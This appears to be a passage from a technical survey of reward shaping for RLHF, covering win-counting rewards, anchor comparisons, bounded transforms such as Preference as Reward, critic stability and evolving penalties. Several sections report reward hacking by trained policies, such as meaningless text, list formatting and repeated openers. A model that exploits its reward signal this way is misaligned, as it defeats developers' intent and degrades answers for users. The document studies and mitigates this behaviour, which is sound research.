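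*IRPO* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defends scores mainly because they take less computation than pairwise comparisons. Its generative reward model reads a single response, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10, so eight responses need eight evaluations. RRM compares each response with four randomly chosen others, which makes 32 comparisons. The policy trained with *IRPO*'s 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 57.3 on MMLU-Pro and 43.3 on GPQA, compared with 56.4 and 41.0 for the policy trained with RRM's model of the same size. *IRPO* takes RRM's results from the RRM paper, so the training runs may differ in other ways. Both benchmarks also consist of multiple-choice questions, which do not test whether a policy writes clearly or adopts the right tone.

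Scoring each response separately takes little compute, but the scores are coarse. The model gave both responses the same score in 11.6% of benchmark pairs. Combining eight evaluations of each response raised its accuracy from 75.1% to 78.7%, but doing this during training would take 64 evaluations for eight responses, twice RRM's 32 comparisons.

It is also unclear whether the gaps between these scores mean anything. Song and colleagues first rewarded their model in proportion to how confidently its scores separated the preferred response from the rejected one. The scores drifted to the extremes of 0 and 10, and accuracy reached only 68.3%. The successful version gives the model +1 if its score for the preferred response exceeds the median of several scores for the rejected one, and −1 otherwise. This teaches the model which response should score higher, but not by how much. Only the written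 grading guide in the prompt, which describes what deserves an 8 or a 4, gives the gaps a fixed meaning. The paper therefore supports judging responses one at a time more than it supports trusting reward magnitudes.

### Counting wins

Wang and colleagues developed their method, ranking-based reward construction, for generative reward models that compare two responses at a time. It counts wins instead of using label probabilities, which tend to collapse when the judge reasons first. In its self-competitive version, the judge compares every pair of sampled responses, and response *i* earns

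$$r_i=\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[y_i\succ y_j],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if $y_i$ wins and 0 if it loses, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. In the anchor-guided version, the opponents are *n* anchor responses $a_1,\dots,a_n$, which a fixed reference policy writes before training:

$$r_i=\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i\succ a_k].$$

A judge that reasons can reach different verdicts on the same pair, so Wang and colleagues also tested a majority vote over eight judgements of each comparison. When the verdicts within a group form a cycle, the self-competitive version resolves the cycle with an approximation to the Kemeny rule.

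They trained the reward models on 40,500 human-labelled comparisons. They then used these reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on 7,500 prompts, with eight sampled responses and eight anchors per prompt. The baselines were a discriminative reward model trained on the same labels and a generative one whose label probability served as the reward. The table shows the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering.

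| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 8.2 hours |
| Label probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 10.5 hours |
| Label probability, judge without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | Not reported |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 15.2 hours |
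| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 11.8 hours |

The strongest version scored 41.3 on AlpacaEval2 and 11.2 on ArenaHardV2, compared with 35.8 and 8.0 for the best baseline on each. These two benchmarks count wins against a competitor's answers, so they closely resemble the training reward. A policy could do well on both while occasionally writing a terrible answer, since a loss counts the same however bad the answer is. WildBench grades each answer separately, so the improvement there, from 50.1 for the best baseline to 59.8, is more convincing.

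The gains varied more in other settings. When the policy answered without reasoning, the best AlpacaEval2 score rose only from 32.5 to 35.2, and voting lowered the anchor version's score slightly, to 34.8. The WildBench score still rose by about eight points. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and smaller reward models, the AlpacaEval2 score rose from 30.9 to 35.8.

Counting wins takes more calls to the judge than making one comparison per response, so Wang and colleagues ran a control with equal numbers of calls, using 3-billion-parameter reward models. They gave the label-probability method the extra calls. It scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval2 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, while the two ranking methods scored 36.4 and 35.8 without voting. Extra computation alone therefore does not explain the ranking methods' higher scores.

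The number of opponents might explain it, though. The label-probability method compares each response with a single reference response, and the control apparently repeats that comparison. The ranking methods use seven or eight different opponents, which should give a finer measure of quality even if the results became rewards in the same way. Averaging label probabilities over the eight anchors would show how much counting wins adds. Unlike Choi's and Niu's groups, Wang and colleagues also didn't convert the discriminative model's scores into ranks, so their experiments don't show whether doing so would have improved that baseline too.

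Repairing cycles gave a modest benefit. Without it, AlpacaEval2 scores fell by 0.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter reward model and 1.9 points with the larger one. Accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points, respectively.

Results worsened when the scale $\alpha$ rose above 1, probably because of the fixed bonus for correct formatting. Without this bonus, $\alpha$ would cancel out. If the best of eight responses is the only one with a formatting mistake, its advantage is −1.93 at $\alpha=0.1$ but +1.50 at $\alpha=10$, where the bonus has little effect.

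### Whether win counts reflect quality gaps

Wang and colleagues state that margin awareness "emerges naturally" from counting wins, because a much better response beats more of its competitors. This holds only if some competitors fall between the two responses being compared in quality. If a consistent judge makes no random errors, neighbours in the ranking differ by exactly one win, however far apart they are in quality. Eight responses get 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and group normalisation turns these into advantages of 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22 for the better half and the negatives of these for the worse half. For the same order of eight responses, Niu and colleagues' rank rewards lead to the same advantages, and GOPO's are 1.31 times as large.

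A judge's random errors restore some information about the gaps between responses, because the judge makes more errors when two responses are close. Suppose the judge prefers sky answer $i$ to sky answer $j$ with probability $\sigma(q_i-q_j)$. The table shows each answer's average number of wins, with ties between votes broken at random.

| | A | B | C | D | Gap C–D divided by gap A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
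| Oracle quality | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Wins, one vote per pair | 2.61 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 2.3 |
| Wins, majority of eight votes | 2.91 | 2.00 | 1.09 | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| Wins, no random errors | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

With single votes, the gap between C and D is correctly larger than the gap between A and B, but only 2.3 times as large rather than 6. Majority voting makes the order more reliable but removes most of this difference between the gaps, because a 5–3 result and an 8–0 result both count as one win. Giving each response its share of the votes instead would keep the averages in the second row and make them less noisy.

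Vote shares would not necessarily train a better policy, since they measure only the judge's consistency. In the control with equal numbers of calls, averaged probabilities, which are similar to vote shares, did worse than majority voting. Voting improved most of the main results even though it flattened the gaps, which suggests that a more accurate order mattered more than the lost gradations.

The paper's pseudocode sorts the responses into a final order and rewards each one according to the number of responses below it, so the rewards are evenly spaced even if two responses won equally often. In this form, the self-competitive version is margin-aware only when the responses' qualities are also evenly spaced.

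### What anchors measure

The claim that rewards are margin-aware is more plausible when they are based on anchors. The share of anchors that a response beats estimates its percentile among the reference policy's responses. Percentiles are proportional to quality only if the reference responses are spread evenly over the quality scale, but they can reveal a large gap in quality even when the spread is uneven.

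Suppose the eight anchors for the sky question have qualities of 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7.5, and the judge makes no errors. A and B each beat all eight, C beats seven and D beats none. These rewards correlate 0.99 with quality, compared with 0.90 for wins within the group, because the many anchors between C and D make the rewards reflect the large gap between them. The result depends on where the anchors lie. If all eight had qualities between 7 and 9, with half of them below 8, A would beat eight, B four, and C and D none. The correlation would fall to 0.70, and C, a good answer, would get the same reward as D.

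Anchors can therefore produce ties between responses of different quality, which violates order preservation. Two responses tie if no anchor lies between them. If they come from the same distribution as the *n* anchors and the judge makes no errors, they tie with probability $2/(n+2)$, which is 20% with eight anchors and 11% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues found that results improved as they added anchors but levelled off or declined slightly at 256. They suspect that so many anchors for one prompt become repetitive.

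In the paper's main experiments, using anchors does not take fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs, although the paper presents anchors as the more efficient option. Comparing all pairs among *m* responses takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, which grows with the square of *m*, although the paper describes the growth as $m\log m$. Comparing each response with *n* anchors takes $mn$ comparisons.

| Sampled responses | All pairs | Eight anchors |
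|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 64 |
| 16 | 120 | 128 |
| 32 | 496 | 256 |

With eight anchors, the two methods require the same number of comparisons at 17 sampled responses. With eight responses, using anchors reduces the number of comparisons only if there are three or fewer anchors.

Training nevertheless took less time with anchors (10.6 hours) than with all pairs (13.2 hours), perhaps because the judge can compare a response with the anchors as soon as the policy finishes writing it, but can compare two responses within the group only when both are finished. The number of comparisons seems to have had little effect on training time on Wang and colleagues' hardware, since voting required eight times as many comparisons but added only 1.2 hours with anchors and 2 hours with all pairs. A developer with less spare capacity for running the judge might see a different result.

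Wang and colleagues also argue that a fixed policy should write the anchors. If the current policy wrote them, the anchors would improve during training, and a response of unchanged quality would earn less and less reward. The paper offers a proof that this change adds an extra term to the gradient and makes training less stable. But GRPO treats rewards as constants when it computes an update, so the update does not include the extra term. Subtracting the group mean also cancels any fall in reward that affects all responses to a prompt equally. Stronger anchors would still change the relative rewards, because they separate good responses from very good ones.

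That change can be useful because fixed anchors eventually become too easy to beat. Suppose each of the policy's responses beats any given anchor 99% of the time, and the comparisons are independent. In 53% of groups, all eight responses will beat all eight anchors, so every reward is the same and the policy learns nothing from them. Comparing responses within the group avoids this because the competing responses improve along with the policy.

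The experiments do not show which effect is stronger, since none of them used anchors from the current policy. With the larger reward model and a reasoning policy, the anchor version scored higher than the self-competitive one on all three chat benchmarks, but it scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval2 with the smaller reward model. It also had the advantage of more than twice as many comparisons per group. Replacing the anchors periodically might keep the target fixed for a while without letting it become too easy, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

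## Bounded rewards and training stability

A win count cannot exceed the number of opponents, but a reward model's score usually has no upper limit. If the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, the scores can keep rising long after quality has stopped improving. Very large rewards are a particular problem for PPO because its critic has to predict them.

### How large rewards disturb the critic

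The critic predicts the return, which is the reward still to come. Most of that reward arrives at the last token, when the reward model scores the finished response. The same opening can lead to good or bad endings, so the critic's best prediction is the average return.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show how variation around that average affects training. Suppose the critic computes its prediction *V* as a weighted sum of internal features *h* and learns by reducing half the squared difference between *V* and the observed return *R*. The gradient for the weights is $(V-R)h$, and its expected squared size is

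$$\|h\|^2\Big[(V-\mathbb{E}[R])^2+\operatorname{Var}(R)\Big].$$

The first term in brackets is the critic's real error and the second is noise. Suppose the critic correctly predicts an average return of 5. If the actual returns are 4 and 6, one response pulls the prediction down by 1 and the other pulls it up by 1. If they are −5 and 15, each pulls by 10, although the prediction is already correct. These pulls cancel over many responses, but may not within a single batch.

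In a test on coding problems, prompts with more variable returns produced larger critic gradients, especially later in training, when the critic's real error had presumably shrunk. Gradient clipping can make this worse because it scales down the whole update when the gradient is too large, so one outlier also shrinks the contributions of ordinary responses. Zhou, Mang and colleagues weight each prompt's critic loss by the inverse of the standard deviation of its returns, which removed most of the imbalance.

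A badly fitted critic distorts the advantages. If the average return is 5 and the critic predicts 2, an average response gets an advantage of about +3, and training reinforces it even though it is no better than average. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that large rewards lead in this way to large advantages and overly aggressive updates.

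Their PPO implementation normalises advantages across each batch, so multiplying every advantage by ten would change nothing. The remaining harm comes from advantages that are wrong relative to one another, and from extreme values that shrink all the others when PPO divides by the standard deviation. Large rewards also outweigh the KL penalty, which PPO subtracts from the reward before it computes advantages.

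Small rewards do not guarantee a stable critic either. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems with rewards of only 0 or 1. The critic still predicted values outside that range, and training was unstable when the advantages relied partly on its predictions. The remedy was to pass the critic's raw output *z* through a function that stays within the possible rewards:

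$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12+\frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\right).$$

The limit made training stable. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, removing it slowed learning and lowered accuracy on a separate maths competition. Qi and colleagues also advise against normalising advantages across a batch. As the policy approaches its best performance, its advantages should shrink towards zero, but normalisation amplifies the remaining noise.

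### Why GRPO is less exposed

GRPO has no critic to destabilise, and group normalisation limits the effect of any single reward. In a group of *m* responses, the advantages add up to zero and their squares add up to *m*. If one response has advantage *a*, the others must add up to −*a*, so their squares add up to at least $a^2/(m-1)$. It follows that

$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{m-1}\le m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |a|\le\sqrt{m-1}.$$

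In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65, even if one response scores a million and the rest score zero. The outlier also affects only its own prompt, whereas an outlier in PPO can spoil the critic's predictions for other prompts.

This limits the size of the update but does not correct its direction. If the extreme score comes from the reward model overrating a bad response, GRPO still reinforces that response as strongly as it can.

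### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues propose two principles for rewards in RLHF. The reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), follows both by applying the logistic function, also known as the sigmoid, to the difference between a response's score *r* and the score of a reference response to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}).$$

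The reference response comes from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Early in training, the difference between the policy's score and the reference score is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. A small increase in the policy's score then adds about a quarter of its size to the reward. Once the policy's score is 4 points above the reference, the same increase adds about a fourteenth as much. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores.

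The paper proves that bounding the rewards also bounds the variance of the return. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, and each further token of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma<1$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(G)\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where *G* is the discounted return. With the discount of 0.999 in their experiments, the limit is one million, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance. A better limit is available, because the shaped reward arrives only once and lies between 0 and 1. Its variance can be at most 0.25, although the KL penalties at each token add some more.

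Fu and colleagues tested PAR by training Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the results against the model before reinforcement learning. That baseline has a win rate of 50% by definition, and it scored 4.56 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. The AlpacaEval2 win rates in the table are adjusted for response length.

| Reward after one epoch of PPO | Formula | AlpacaEval2 | MT-Bench |
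|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | $r$ | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped | $r$, limited to $\mu\pm s$ | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Standardised | $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Here $\mu$ and *s* are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the running minimum and maximum. The unshaped score led to severe reward hacking. In one case, the model answered a request for presentation slides with a string of technical words that had almost no meaning.

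After one epoch, min-max scaling did nearly as well as PAR, although it does not saturate. At any given moment it is a linear function of the score, so it preserves the ratios between reward gaps. Most of the improvement in that epoch therefore did not depend on saturation. In a second epoch, the win rate declined with min-max scaling but held steady with PAR.

Clipping and standardisation probably failed because their reference points move. As scores rise, so does the running mean, which raises the upper limit for clipping. A policy that keeps finding higher scores can therefore keep earning larger rewards under clipping, and above-average scores always earn a positive reward under standardisation. The running range in min-max scaling also moves, but it retains the low scores from early in training, so a given difference in score changes the reward less as the range widens.

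The comparison may also favour methods that produce small rewards. The stated KL coefficient is 0.005, and a fixed coefficient restrains the policy more when rewards are smaller. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with unshaped rewards. Tuning the coefficient for each method would show how much of PAR's lead comes from the shape of its reward.

PAR also barely improved the best checkpoint, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.1% win rate comes from a policy that had already collapsed, and stopping the run earlier would have given a much better one. PAR's main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the stopping point matters less. The reward levels off while the policy is still good, which gives the developer a signal to stop.

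### Other models and algorithms

In further tests on Anthropic's helpfulness data, unshaped PPO collapsed with two of four models. The win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 policy fell to zero, while PAR kept training stable. With Qwen3-4B-Base, training did not collapse with or without PAR, and PAR made little difference.

The effect was smaller under GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with unshaped scores but ended near 62% with PAR. DPO reached about 74%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, unshaped GRPO finished at 84% and PAR at 81%.

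The missing critic is one explanation for the smaller effect. Another is that group normalisation undoes much of the saturation. Suppose four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. PAR turns these scores into nearly equal rewards of 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999. Group normalisation then produces advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91, so the update is as large as it was before the rewards levelled off. In PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward and gains influence as the other differences shrink. Standard GRPO adds the penalty separately, so saturation does not increase the penalty's influence.

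A reward can be bounded without levelling off. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets each response's reward to the share of its group that it equals or beats according to the reward model. This caps the reward at 1 and limits the influence of extreme scores. The pressure to score higher remains because the comparison group improves with the policy, so there is always a best and a worst response unless their scores tie. In the paper's tests, this method gave better and more consistent results than GRPO across reward models of different sizes.

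### The conflict with margin awareness

PAR preserves the order of responses because the sigmoid always increases, but it does not preserve the margins between their scores. If four responses score 0, 2, 4 and 6 points above the reference, their rewards are about 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00. The three equal score gaps of 2 become reward gaps of about 0.38, 0.10 and 0.02.

How much the sigmoid distorts the gaps between rewards depends on the reference. Sky answers A, B, C and D have qualities of 9, 8, 7 and 1, so the gap between C and D should be six times the gap between A and B. If the reference is as good as C, it is 3.3 times as large. If the reference is as bad as D, A and B get rewards of 0.9997 and 0.9991 and are practically tied. If the reference is as good as A, the gap between C and D is only half the gap between A and B, because C and D are both well below the reference and the sigmoid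 flattens low scores as well as high ones.

PAR can also use several references and average the results:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref},m}).$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that the response beats one reference, so the average is the expected share of wins against all of them. For example, a response that scores 4 would beat references scoring 1, 3 and 5 with probabilities of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27. Its reward is the average, 0.65, or about two expected wins out of three. Counting wins against anchors estimates the same quantity, up to a constant factor. One reference worked about as well as ten in Fu and colleagues' tests, possibly because the sigmoid gives a graded probability rather than the win or loss of a single verdict.

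The argument for saturation is that large gaps between high scores are often false. Fu and colleagues compared PAR's reward with the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together up to a reward of about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, and then the relationship weakened. If higher scores no longer mean better responses, keeping the gaps between them only preserves errors. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) similarly finds that many popular reward models are oversensitive to trivial differences and that grouping their scores into clusters led to better policies under GRPO.

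Reward model errors also do the most damage when they affect the highest-reward responses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the starting policy. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, 63% of its responses come from the top tenth of rewards and less than 1% from the bottom half. A reward model that misorders the top tenth therefore does serious harm to the policy. One that orders only the top responses correctly can be nearly as good as a perfect one.

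This result also shows a drawback of saturation. If the top responses matter most, the reward should distinguish excellent answers from good ones, and PAR makes that distinction fainter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead tried to make the reward more accurate for top responses. They had GPT-4.1 write grading criteria for each prompt and refine them by comparing strong answers. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the initial criteria to 34.4% after four rounds of comparing varied, very good answers. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, which may have raised the win rate, but scores on a separate health benchmark rose too. Saturation is therefore most useful when the developer has no better way to judge the best responses.

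### The log-sigmoid transformation

An earlier method levels off only at the top. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use

$$u=\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}).$$

They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a reference response, and they want the policy to behave as if it sampled responses from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and kept the good ones. If $\beta$ adjusts the strength of this filtering, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good})^{1/\beta}$. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u/\beta}$, so the two match when $u=\log P(\text{good})$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the formula above.

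Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With $\beta=1$ and raw scores, training multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies them by only 1.01.

The table shows how three transformations treat a score relative to the reference.

| Score minus reference | −6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
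| Sigmoid (PAR) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Log-sigmoid | −6.00 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Clipping at −2 and 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Well below the reference, the log-sigmoid follows the score almost exactly, so it preserves the gaps among bad responses, whereas PAR gives a bad response and a dangerous one nearly the same reward. But the log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so extremely low scores can still destabilize a critic's training. Clipping violates order preservation because it gives all responses beyond a limit the same reward.

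Wang, Nagpal and colleagues subtract a reference from the raw score and take the log-sigmoid of the result. They usually set the reference at the 85th percentile of the original model's scores for each prompt. In their PPO runs, this transformed reward did better than the raw score at every level of KL divergence they tried, and the policy relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists. Without the reference, the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw score, and subtracting the reference alone made no difference.

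These results are hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' comparison, in which the same transformation scored 47.6%. The two papers used different models and data, and the earlier one varied the strength of the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues' later result may therefore reflect a penalty that was too weak for this reward.

The log-sigmoid can also combine several rewards. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the sum of the transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness is the log-probability that a response is both helpful and harmless. Adding raw scores instead lets a high score on one quality make up for failure on the other. For example, a response with a 90% chance of being good on each quality has the same total raw score as one with a 45% chance of being helpful and a 99% chance of being harmless, but the first response has an 81% chance of being both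 and the second about 45%.

Multiplying the two probabilities requires the judgements to be independent once the response is known. If two reward models measure nearly the same thing, the formula counts it twice. A response with a 50% chance of being good would then get a combined probability of 25%, although the true figure is close to 50%.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Bounding the reward also protects against a weakness of the KL penalty. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a reward has a heavy upper tail under the starting policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the tail comes from errors in the reward model, true quality may not improve.

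Suppose the reward exceeds *t* with probability $1/t^2$ under the starting policy. If a new policy produces rewards above 1,000 in 1% of responses instead of one in a million, and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises by about 20 and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.08. If it instead produces rewards above 100,000 in one of every 10,000 responses, the average rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001. The KL penalty is small because almost all responses stay the same. If the tail were exponential, moving 1% of responses above 1,000 would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

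A bound on each response's reward prevents this, because rare responses can no longer contribute enormous amounts to the average. The bound must apply before averaging. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding only the average reward can make matters worse, since a policy that already has a high average gains more by reducing its KL divergence than by improving its responses.

Current reward models do not seem to have this problem. The two that Kwa and colleagues tested had scores consistent with light tails, although they could not search all possible responses. Reward hacking still occurs, and they suspect this is because the features that inflate a score also tend to lower quality. Heavy tails are therefore more a possible cause of failure in future reward models than an explanation for reward hacking in current ones.

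Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made rewards heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to a power of up to 10 and keeping their signs, which preserves the order of the responses. With a power of 8, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561, and the middle response's group-normalised advantage falls from 0 to −0.66. GRPO with a KL penalty became unstable on such rewards, so group normalisation does not fully protect against them. Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily, made the results more stable.

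Bounding the reward discards useful information when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Large gains and losses are a genuine part of its performance, but a bounded reward would give it no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

### Penalties that change during training

None of these transformations can correct the order of responses. If the reward model scores a bad response above a good one, any increasing function of its scores keeps them in that order. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) argue in *GEOALIGN* that scaling also does not account for how two responses with equally high scores can push the policy in conflicting directions. They compare the model's internal states for better- and worse-scoring responses, and replace responses that point in an unusual direction with others to the same prompt. This gave better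 results than PAR on dialogue and maths with two Qwen3 models.

A method from October 2026 changes the reward itself. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, subtract a penalty for each undesirable habit that a response displays:

$$r=r_{\text{RM}}-0.5\,n.$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, and *n* is the number of habits from the current penalty list that a judge finds in the response. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for habits that training seems to be rewarding, and can add one penalty to the list. Penalties come off the list when the policy no longer triggers them.

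The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on counselling and on creative writing. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The last two rows of the table are averages over late checkpoints.

| Measure | Counselling, score only | Counselling, with penalties | Writing, score only | Writing, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark result | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
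| Late benchmark result | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Late reward-model score | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The penalties lowered the reward model's score but improved the benchmark results. Unlike PAR, they also improved the best checkpoint, as one would expect if they corrected the ranking of some responses. Without the penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not prevent reward hacking.

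A half-point penalty matters much more in counselling, where the late score was about 1, than in writing, where it was about 12. The total penalty can also grow with the list of penalised habits, which reached 20 over the counselling run, although not all were in force at once. A habit such as opening with "Okay" is a fault only when repeated across replies, so the same response can earn different rewards at different points in training.
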